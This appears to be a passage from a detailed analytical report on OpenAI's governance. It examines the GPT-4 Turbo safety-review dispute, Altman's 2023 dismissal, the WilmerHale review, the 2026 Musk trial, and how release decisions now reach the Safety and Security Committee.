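On current evidence, Altman probably described the legal advice to Murati incorrectly, and GPT-4 Turbo probably had its review anyway. Reports that it "skipped" the DSB go beyond what Murati said.

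### Room for an honest mistake

Murati's testimony does not establish what Altman believed when he spoke to her, so it does not show whether he lied. Her "No" means that the statement was false as she understood it. Peters writes that Altman "lied to her", which is a natural reading of the exchange, but Murati described the gap between the two men as "misalignment".

The confusion most likely arose over the rule's scope. The published rule covered models above a capability threshold, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether an updated version of an approved model counted as a new one. Kwon might have told Altman that the contract with Microsoft did not strictly require another review for a modified GPT-4, and Altman might have passed on only that part of the advice. Kwon might then have told Murati that OpenAI should do the review anyway. Peters paraphrases Murati as saying that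 she sent the model to the DSB "to be safe", which suggests that the rule was unclear to her too.

Altman could also have spoken to someone other than Kwon. Peters reports that Altman cited the legal department, while Sutskever's memo cites Kwon's opinion. If another lawyer in the department had told Altman that no review was necessary, his statement would have been partly true. But Murati, who heard the statement, apparently took it as a claim about Kwon or about a decision he would know of, since she checked with him.

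The two episodes together make these explanations harder to accept. In each, Altman's version made a release seem freer to go ahead than it was. If he were merely vague about the DSB, he should sometimes have made the opposite error and said that an approved feature still needed review. Nobody has reported such an error, but nobody would have had much reason to, because an unnecessary review does little harm. The people collecting complaints in 2023 were looking for statements that had caused trouble.

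McCauley testified about a similar incident, in which Altman lied to another director by saying that she wanted Toner removed from the board. If both stories are true, he twice attributed an opinion to an absent person who did not hold it. But this accusation comes from a director who voted to dismiss him, and the incident had nothing to do with the DSB.

Altman took the stand the week after jurors saw Murati's deposition. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he faced claims that he is a prolific liar. He does not appear to have given a detailed public answer about the conversation with Murati or about what Kwon told him. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in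 him, he said, "That will be a better question for them."

Lawyers on both sides had reason to overstate their case. Musk has called Altman a "liar" and a "swindler", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), so his lawyers had every reason to present confusion as deliberate deception, while OpenAI's lawyers had as much reason to explain away a lie. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever, they focused on how little he knew first-hand, which weakens his memo but does not affect Murati's own testimony.

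### Murati's complaint about management

Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and she did not describe the episode mainly as a safety failure. She said she had a hard job in a complicated organisation and wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. Khaleej Times quotes her as worried about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

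Murati had been saying so for some time. A trial exhibit dated 30 September 2022, which Field quotes at length, lists complaints about Altman's management that she apparently gave to him directly. She blamed "constant panic" over projects, people and goals for "chaos and churn" in the company, and wrote that Altman often told her two things at once that seemed to conflict. She asked him to raise his concerns with her so that she would not learn of them from others. When he was unsure how something was going, she wanted him to come to her and set up detailed reviews until he was satisfied that he understood it.

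The document predates GPT-4 Turbo by a year, so Murati did not invent her complaint about conflicting messages after the dismissal. She described a chief executive who spoke before he had the facts and told different people different things. This gives some support to the innocent reading, since such a person could misreport a lawyer's advice without meaning to deceive anyone. In the passages Field quotes, Murati complains about priorities, pressure and a revenue target of $100 million, but does not mention missed safety reviews.

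Her behaviour in November 2023 is consistent with this. Days after Altman's dismissal, she was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return, and she later testified that the directors' decision had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". If she had thought he was trying to get dangerous models past the DSB, she would have been less likely to want him back. But she may have feared the company's collapse more than she distrusted him, so the letter is weak evidence of what she thought about the DSB.

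In a safety process, though, bad management and bad safety practice are harder to separate than her answer suggests. The DSB could review a model only if someone sent it one. Murati was the executive responsible, and by her account Altman told her that this was unnecessary. The model reached the DSB because she doubted him enough to ask Kwon. A newer or more trusting manager might have taken Altman's word and never sent the model for review.

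*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's team, made a similar point at the trial: "If something needs to be subject to safety review, it needs to happen." Even if GPT-4 Turbo was no more dangerous than GPT-4, nobody could be sure of that beforehand, and the next model might have been more dangerous. The review, if it took place as Murati says, seems to have approved GPT-4 Turbo.

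McCauley testified that the directors did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" that the information they received allowed them to make informed decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. For directors who already had these doubts, GPT-4 Turbo itself mattered less than the fact that a senior executive had checked one of Altman's statements about the DSB and found it wrong, as Toner had with the enhancements.

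### What a register would show a director

Toner had to ask for documents because, as far as is publicly known, the directors had no standing list of the DSB's decisions. A simple register would have saved her the trouble. In an invented example, a company wants to add three features to a model, and on 1 February the chief executive tells the directors that the review panel has approved all of them. The panel's register reads as follows:

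| Feature | Review date | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks aloud | 12 January | Approved | Must refuse to imitate real people |
| Sends emails for the user | 12 January | Deferred | Team must repeat the phishing tests |
| Remembers earlier conversations | None | None | None |

A director reading the register could see within a minute that the panel had approved one feature, postponed another and never considered the last. The chief executive need not have lied. A manager may have written that "the meeting on 12 January went well", and the chief executive may have assumed that all three features were on the agenda. Either way, the director can use the register to correct the mistake without accusing anyone. The director can also use the conditions column to ask whether the approved feature really does refuse to imitate real people.

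Spot checks work less well than a complete list. Toner could hardly have missed the problem, because two of the three claims were wrong and checking any two would reveal at least one. Mistakes are usually rarer. If managers report 20 approvals and two are wrong, a director who asks for five documents at random has only a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Even a director who spends three hours a week on the job could read all 20 lines of a register in a few minutes and find both.

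The register has gaps, and some are easier to close than others.

| Error | Would a director see it? |
|---|---|
| A manager reports a postponed feature as approved | Yes |
| A manager leaves out a condition | Yes |
| The company releases a feature before its review | Only if the register includes launch dates |
| A manager claims a legal exemption that no lawyer gave | Only if the lawyer must sign each exemption |
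| The company changes the model after its review | Only if the register identifies the version |
| The company accepts a condition and then ignores it | No |
| The reviewers miss a danger | No |
| Nobody enters a release at all | No |

The last error is the hardest to catch, because directors can't question an entry that is missing from the register. Microsoft's test in India would probably have been missing from any register OpenAI kept, since OpenAI's managers may not have known about it. The remedy is to compare the register with an independent list of everything that people outside the companies can use, including small tests. A joint body would need a list from each company, and OpenAI's directors would still depend on Microsoft's list being complete.

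If the chief executive's staff compile the register from what he tells them, it will repeat his mistakes. The person who takes the minutes of the review should write each entry on the day of the decision, and directors should be able to open the register without asking a manager. This would cost OpenAI little, but some entries would contain sensitive information about unreleased models, so the company would need to restrict who could read them. The bigger risk is that directors come to treat "approved" as meaning "safe" and stop asking how good the review was.

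For GPT-4 Turbo, Murati could have checked the register for an exemption signed by Kwon instead of asking him, and a blank space would have meant that no lawyer had yet agreed. But she asked Kwon and, by her account, sent the model for review, so the finished register would have contained an ordinary entry with a date and a decision. A director reading it in November 2023 would have learned, correctly, that the DSB had reviewed the model, but not that the chief executive had told Murati that no review was necessary. The directors could learn that only from Murati or from someone she had told.

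## How the allegations were examined: the dismissal, the 2024 review and the 2026 trial

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and the company agreed to take him back four days later. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal, and in 2026 a federal jury heard from many of the people involved. Neither the published summary of the review nor the jury's verdict established whether a model was released without a required approval or whether Altman misstated what the DSB had decided, and no other official finding has done so.

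### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever, who was a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, put the case against Altman in writing. In his October 2025 deposition, partly public as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

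He took his complaints to the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and he produced a 52-page memo. Republic World's *OpenAI showdown*, which covers his live testimony, reports that he spent about a year gathering evidence. The deposition suggests he spent the year thinking about it and collected the evidence when the directors asked.

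The first page of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent them the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, as did much of its other material. For example, the memo said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, citing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not ask Brockman about a claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and said, "It didn't occur to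 me."

The Y Combinator story is at least disputed. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has said that he did not want Altman to leave. Mowshowitz discusses Graham's remarks in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* and concludes that Altman held two incompatible jobs and gave one up when told to choose, which Mowshowitz calls "effectively fired" at most. An error in that story would not make the section on GPT-4 Turbo wrong, because Murati was part of the GPT-4 Turbo conversation herself. But the directors were relying on a document whose author had checked very little of it.

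### How much of the case concerned launches

Three lists give a rough idea of how many of the complaints against Altman concerned releases or the DSB.

| List | Complaints | About releases or the DSB |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a lawyer read to McCauley in her deposition | 6 | 4 |
| Complaints in Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's article | 8 | 4 |
| Parts of Sutskever's memo that OpenAI's lawyer raised in the public extracts | 5 | 1 |

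The same four episodes appear in the first two lists: ChatGPT, the test in India, the GPT-4 enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo. The other complaints in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* are about money and management. For instance, Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's investment fund, and had promised both Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research.

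About half of the directors' examples therefore concerned launches, but launches probably accounted for less than half of their reasons for dismissing Altman. Hagey considered the lie about McCauley wanting Toner off the board to be the worst. The directors had also known since 2022 that nobody told them about ChatGPT, yet they kept Altman on for another year. In 2023, two senior executives said they didn't trust Altman either, and the older episodes then looked like part of a pattern. Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

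### An announcement without examples

In their announcement, the directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities", but they gave no examples (Fortune, 2023). In a statement after she left the board, Toner said that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023).

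Mowshowitz, following Hagey, says the directors' silence was largely an attempt to protect Murati, because they could not describe the evidence without revealing who had supplied it. But they did not give their reasons even to Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive.

Protecting her also doesn't explain why the directors left out the ChatGPT launch. Anyone on the board could have complained about it, so naming it would not have exposed her. They may have thought it would sound trivial on its own. Toner later said that Altman could explain away any single incident, and that only the pattern was convincing. The directors had decided not to publish any examples, so they could not show that pattern.

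Brockman resigned in protest, and Murati soon turned against the decision. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

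Sutskever then signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he testified he did to keep the company from being destroyed. On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman and Brockman would come back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. Asked in 2025 about the process before the dismissal, Sutskever called it "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

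### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers as a committee to oversee a review. According to OpenAI, they interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The committee hired the firm on 8 December 2023 and announced the outcome on 8 March 2024.

OpenAI's own summary is the main public source for what the lawyers did and found. They conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked at the issues people had raised with the old board and at others they identified themselves. Their findings, as OpenAI reported them, were these:

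- A breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal.
- The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Nor was it a response to how fast OpenAI was developing its models, to the state of its finances or to what it had told investors, customers or partners.
- The directors' announcement accurately described their decision and their reasons.
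- The directors acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had broad discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI did not publish the report itself. The summary does not mention the DSB, ChatGPT, India or GPT-4 Turbo. The lawyers interviewed Sutskever, and if they also read his memo, they knew about the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. They could have asked Kwon what he told Altman and searched for the approvals of the GPT-4 enhancements, but whether they did either is not public.

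The finding on product safety concerns the directors' motives and is compatible with every allegation about safety reviews, though people have often taken it to mean that those allegations were unfounded. Suppose a head teacher tells the school's governors that the building has passed a fire inspection, and they learn that no inspector came. They might dismiss the head for misleading them while believing that the building is safe. A lawyer could then correctly write that the dismissal did not arise out of concerns about fire safety.

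The finding that the announcement was accurate is more helpful to the former directors. It establishes that they gave their real reasons, but not quite that Altman had been less than candid, because directors can state their reasons honestly and still be mistaken.

A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's essay drew the opposite inference from the last finding, arguing that lies to a board would surely mandate removal, so WilmerHale presumably found no evidence of any. This is possible, but a board with broad discretion can usually choose to keep a chief executive who has misled it. The lawyers could therefore have written that Altman's conduct "did not mandate" removal even if it gave the directors good grounds to dismiss him.

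The committee may also not have been fully independent, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied could have restarted the crisis. But the former directors had asked them to serve, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. The summary criticises the old board's haste but accepts that its announcement was honest. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the former directors had acted in good faith. A committee that only wanted to vindicate Altman would probably have been less generous to the old board.

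### The exchange in The Economist

In May 2024, shortly before Toner's podcast interview, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, as Fortune reported. They cited their experience at OpenAI as evidence. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, and Mowshowitz's readers quoted the main passages of the reply in comments under his essay.

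The new directors wrote that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They said the two had given "ample input" to the WilmerHale review, which had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They also pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

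Taylor and Summers quoted WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused Altman's dismissal, but they wrote as if WilmerHale had decided that no safety concern could have justified dismissing him. Their point about ChatGPT helps explain why Altman might not have mentioned the launch, but they did not say that he had.

Their own experience of Altman is also weak evidence about his candour in 2022, because a chief executive whom one board has just dismissed for a lack of candour has every reason to be candid with the next. The praise was also awkwardly timed, because Altman had just had to apologise for documents that threatened to strip departing employees of shares they had already earned. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote.

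Mowshowitz noticed that Taylor's response to the podcast did not dispute any of Toner's specific claims, and called it close to a corroboration. That is too strong, because a chairman may have legal or commercial reasons to avoid arguing about particular incidents. Toner and McCauley had not yet published documents that would let readers check what they said.

### What the jury had to decide

Musk's suit was about money and the purpose of a charity. He said that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by using his early support for a nonprofit to build a business that enriched them, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The trial covered three claims: that they and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust created by his $38 million in donations, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk wanted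 up to $134 billion, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

The defendants denied all of this. They argued that Musk's donations came without conditions, that he had sued too late, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

None of the three claims required jurors to decide whether the DSB had approved a model. Musk's lawyers used the launches to suggest that OpenAI had abandoned its mission and that Altman was not truthful. Even if Musk had won on every claim, the verdict would not have established that Altman misled Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, because jurors could have found for Musk on other grounds.

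The trial opened on 27 April 2026, and jurors heard more than 20 witnesses. Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Taylor testified in court, while Toner, McCauley and Murati appeared on video. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited some of the safety evidence. She did not allow Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, to tell jurors that advanced AI might cause human extinction, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

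On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that they had to decide whether he had sued in time before considering anything else. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the claim of a breach. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form.

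The verdict was advisory, so the judge made the final decision. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she accepted the verdict at once, saying there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that a written ruling would follow.

Lead lawyers for both sides acknowledged that the case had ended without resolving the merits. Steven Molo, for Musk, called the decision "technical". William Savitt, for OpenAI, welcomed it but accepted that it did not settle whether his clients had stayed true to the mission. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, said the jury "never reached a single question this trial was supposed to answer."

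Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult, because his deadline for suing was a question of fact and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled. Musk's many other claims, which the judge had set aside for later, were still pending when the trial ended.

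### What an expert said a nonprofit's board should tolerate

David Schizer, the former law school dean who testified for Musk's side, gave the most direct opinion on what OpenAI's directors should have done about a missed review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo asked him what certain assumed facts would mean for a nonprofit. One assumption was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one.

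Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model later proved safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. He was an expert on the duties of boards, and his role was not to establish whether Altman had done these things.

Murati testified that she sent GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB, so half of the assumption is probably false. If she did send it, Schizer's opinion about a release without review does not apply. The part about a false statement still applies, but less strongly. A board would still want to know that its chief executive had misreported legal advice about a safety review, but if the review had gone ahead, it might reasonably choose a warning over a dismissal.

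Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, cross-examined Schizer on other matters. He suggested that Schizer knew nothing about AI and could not value OpenAI's technology. He pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know what directors owe a nonprofit, and that better oversight would have left the nonprofit with more money.

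This was a sensible defence to a suit about a charity's assets, but it barely addressed safety reviews. Jackson does not appear to have challenged the assumption about GPT-4 Turbo, although Murati's testimony would have made it easy. Schizer's fee also gave jurors some reason for caution. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000, which implies 200 to 250 hours of work for one side.

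### What Altman, Taylor and Nadella have said about safety reviews

Altman, Taylor and Satya Nadella have said little in public about the DSB. In court, Altman defended his character in general terms. Bloomberg reported that Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and that Altman answered, "I believe so." When Molo put it to him that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said, "I have heard people say that."

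Taylor's public comments concern the WilmerHale review and his own dealings with Altman, both of which came after the disputed releases. Nadella, as Microsoft's chief executive, would be well placed to explain why Bing users in India had GPT-4 before the DSB approved it, but he does not appear to have done so. Microsoft's explanations came from its press office.

### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

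Sworn testimony is the best public evidence, but a witness under oath may still lack first-hand knowledge. Sutskever's account of GPT-4 Turbo was second-hand, which came out when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the people named in his memo one by one. Nobody has been able to question the anonymous sources behind Hagey's article in the same way.

Those sources may also overlap with the witnesses. Mowshowitz presumes, without inside knowledge, that Murati was a key source for the article. If he is right, Sutskever's memo, the article and the deposition all give her account of GPT-4 Turbo, so they amount to one piece of evidence rather than three.

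Microsoft's admission about India is more credible than its earlier denial because the admission hurt the company. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review is harder to assess. The lawyers had access to more documents and witnesses than any journalist, but OpenAI decided which of their conclusions to publish. The full report could be the best evidence on the enhancements and on GPT-4 Turbo, if the lawyers looked into them.

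Memories recorded years later are more reliable for some facts than for others. Toner first spoke publicly about the ChatGPT launch 18 months after it happened. She is unlikely to have misremembered learning of it from Twitter, because that was a striking way for a director to find out. Altman's exact words about three approvals in the winter of 2022 would be much easier to get wrong, and minutes or an email from the time would be better evidence than anyone's recollection.

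Nearly everyone involved also had something to gain. Musk's company competes with OpenAI, and in 2025 he led an unsuccessful $97 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. But he left the board in 2018 and is not the source of any of the launch allegations, so his motives give more reason to question how his lawyers presented them than whether they are true. Toner and McCauley have reason to defend the dismissal. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding that its chief executive had lied about safety reviews could have made the sale much harder.

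Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start another AI company, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had little to gain from confirming that he had once accused Altman of a pattern of lying, which makes that part of his testimony more believable. Stressing how much of the memo was second-hand helped OpenAI, but he was specific enough about whom he had and hadn't spoken to that those people could easily contradict him.

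## How release decisions have reached OpenAI's directors since 2023

Toner had to ask for documents to find out what the DSB had approved. On 18 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return, OpenAI published a policy in which it promised to give the directors safety documents without being asked. OpenAI dropped that promise in 2025, but by then the directors had a committee that could stop a release.

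### Monthly reports to the directors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered only catastrophic risks, those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Staff would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the ability to act without human help. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated high or critical with its safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still rated critical.

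A Preparedness team ran the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from different parts of the company, judged the evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designated, then made the decision, and the directors could reverse it.

The directors could get their information without going through the chief executive. The Preparedness team was to send a monthly report to the SAG, management and the directors at the same time. When the SAG's chair passed a case to management, the directors were to receive it too. In an example that OpenAI worked through, testers find that a newly trained model rates high for persuasion, and the SAG recommends safeguards. The chief executive and the directors receive the same documents, so the directors could check his account of the SAG's advice against their own copy.

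The arrangement had weaknesses. Management appointed the SAG's members, though it was to consult the directors first. It could also make decisions without the SAG and change how often the monthly report came out. The directors would have learned from the reports how dangerous a model was, but not necessarily when OpenAI meant to launch it, so the reports might not have prevented a repeat of the ChatGPT complaint. The arrangement also dealt only with catastrophic risks, which would not have included a chatbot that insulted people in India.

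The release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 led to the first public dispute about how OpenAI was applying the framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to keep to its launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It is not publicly known whether the directors heard how little time the testers had. They could have received an accurate report that the model had passed its tests without learning that the testers were rushed.

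### A committee that began with Altman on it

The directors formed the SSC on 28 May 2024, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4o and the same day Toner's podcast interview came out. OpenAI (2024) named four directors as members, with Bret Taylor as chair alongside Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five members were employees, including the heads of preparedness and security, so six of the nine original members worked for OpenAI, counting Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June when he became a director.

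The committee's first job was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days and make recommendations to the full board. Employees who ran those processes could be useful members for that review. But the committee was also supposed to advise on critical safety decisions. Under the framework, Altman made those decisions unless he delegated them, so as a committee member he would have been helping to oversee himself.

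After the 90-day review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) that the SSC would become an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, so no executive remained. Management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

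OpenAI also promised the SSC regular technical reports, including on models already in use, and regular contact with the safety and security teams. That contact could be especially useful, because a tester who thought a briefing was too optimistic would have a chance to say so. In 2022, Labenz had needed a friend's introduction to reach a director.

OpenAI said the SSC had reviewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The committee looked at the criteria OpenAI used to decide whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of the model's safety tests. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September. The directors' resolution on the SSC's powers dates from 15 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. If the SSC reviewed o1 before its release, it did so without those powers and probably while Altman was still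 a member.

### What OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025

OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which changed what the directors could expect to receive. That version was still in force in early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, although OpenAI had promised to revise it.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
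|---|---|---|
| Regular report | The Preparedness team sends one every month to the SAG, management and the directors | No such report |
| Cases from the SAG | The chair sends them to management and shares them with the directors | The SAG sends them to management |
| Other documents | The directors receive them without asking | The SSC can require them from management |
| Members of the SAG | Management appoints them after consulting the directors | Management appoints them |
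| Outside checks on tests | The directors can ask for an audit | OpenAI arranges outside tests if it thinks a release warrants them |
| Reversing a decision | The directors can do so | The directors can do so |

The new version kept one sentence about the directors almost word for word, but applied it to the SSC. The sentence provided for "visibility into processes" and the power to review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI listed 12 main changes at the end of the document, including one about governance, but did not mention that the monthly report had been removed.

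One possible innocent explanation is that the older rules looked redundant once OpenAI had promised briefings and regular reports to the SSC, which did not exist in 2023. But the replacement was weaker in one respect, because the briefings come from management, which also decides whether to release the model, whereas the monthly report came from the people who ran the tests. Directors can demand the underlying documents, but they will only ask if they suspect that the briefing left something out.

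Other parts of the new version were improvements. OpenAI extended the framework to significant new features of an existing model and to small updates that turn out to make a model much more capable. If it is unclear whether a model needs review, the SAG decides. A rule like that might have settled the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information.

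OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. It refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for release decisions, so it did not restore the monthly report. OpenAI must present material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* to the SSC.

### The restructuring of October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in return for not objecting when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI signed the agreement with California on 27 October 2025, the day before it announced the new structure.

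The SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not to the company that builds the models. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation and the company were to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can also require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would normally allow its release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

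This is much more power over releases than the directors had in 2022. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the arrangement was unusual and was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

But the contract between the Foundation and the company is not public, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety or security matter. The SSC's authority also covers only the nonprofit and the organisations it controls. Microsoft is not one of them, so the SSC could not halt another test like the one in India unless OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft allowed it to.

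The agreement with California lets Kolter, the SSC's chair, attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, although he sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He also receives whatever managers regularly send the company's board, and anything else they send it about AI safety and security. If managers tell neither board about a failed test, Kolter has no automatic right to hear of it, though the SSC can still demand a report.

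The agreement also addresses the directors' lack of staff. The company must give the Foundation free access to the employees, models and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore ask for an analyst to read the SAG's files, and its members could try a new model themselves. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation's first full-time hires, announced that March, worked mostly on grants and general operations.

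### Directors who sit on both boards

In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they oversaw. Kolter sat only on the Foundation's board.

One advantage of the overlap is that a director who attends the company's meetings learns about its plans without waiting for someone to tell the Foundation. Both boards must also put the mission first on safety matters, so a director should not have to take a different view in each role.

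The arrangement is less reassuring if directors have accepted a risk on the company's board and later have to judge it on the Foundation's. Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors appointed in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A delayed release could cost OpenAI's customers money as well as OpenAI, though these ties do not prove that any director would put revenue before safety.

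Both attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director sit only on the Foundation's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, must stay off the company's board. California's version refers to "at least one current" director in addition to the chair, which, read literally, would mean someone who was already a Foundation director in October 2025.

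Sometime after early September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This arrangement meets Delaware's requirement as long as Kolter also stays off the company's board. It meets California's if "current" means a director at the deadline, which is the more natural reading of the rule's purpose.

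Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training on human ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. He advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and any matters concerning OpenAI.

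Toner and McCauley had wanted a safety expert on the board. The SSC now has at least two members who could tell from a technical report that a test was badly designed, but only if they receive the report.

### From a test result to the SSC

OpenAI's preparation of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 is an example of how the current process works. The company concluded that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in the framework. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Several people or groups handle the documents about such a model.

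| Stage | Document | Author | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff test what the model can do | Capabilities Report | OpenAI staff | SAG |
| Staff plan protections and test them | Safeguards Report | OpenAI staff | SAG |
| The SAG weighs the remaining risk | Recommendation and reasons | SAG | Management |
| Management decides on the release | Decision | Chief executive or delegate | Not specified |
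| The directors oversee the decision | Briefing on safety evaluations | Management | SSC |

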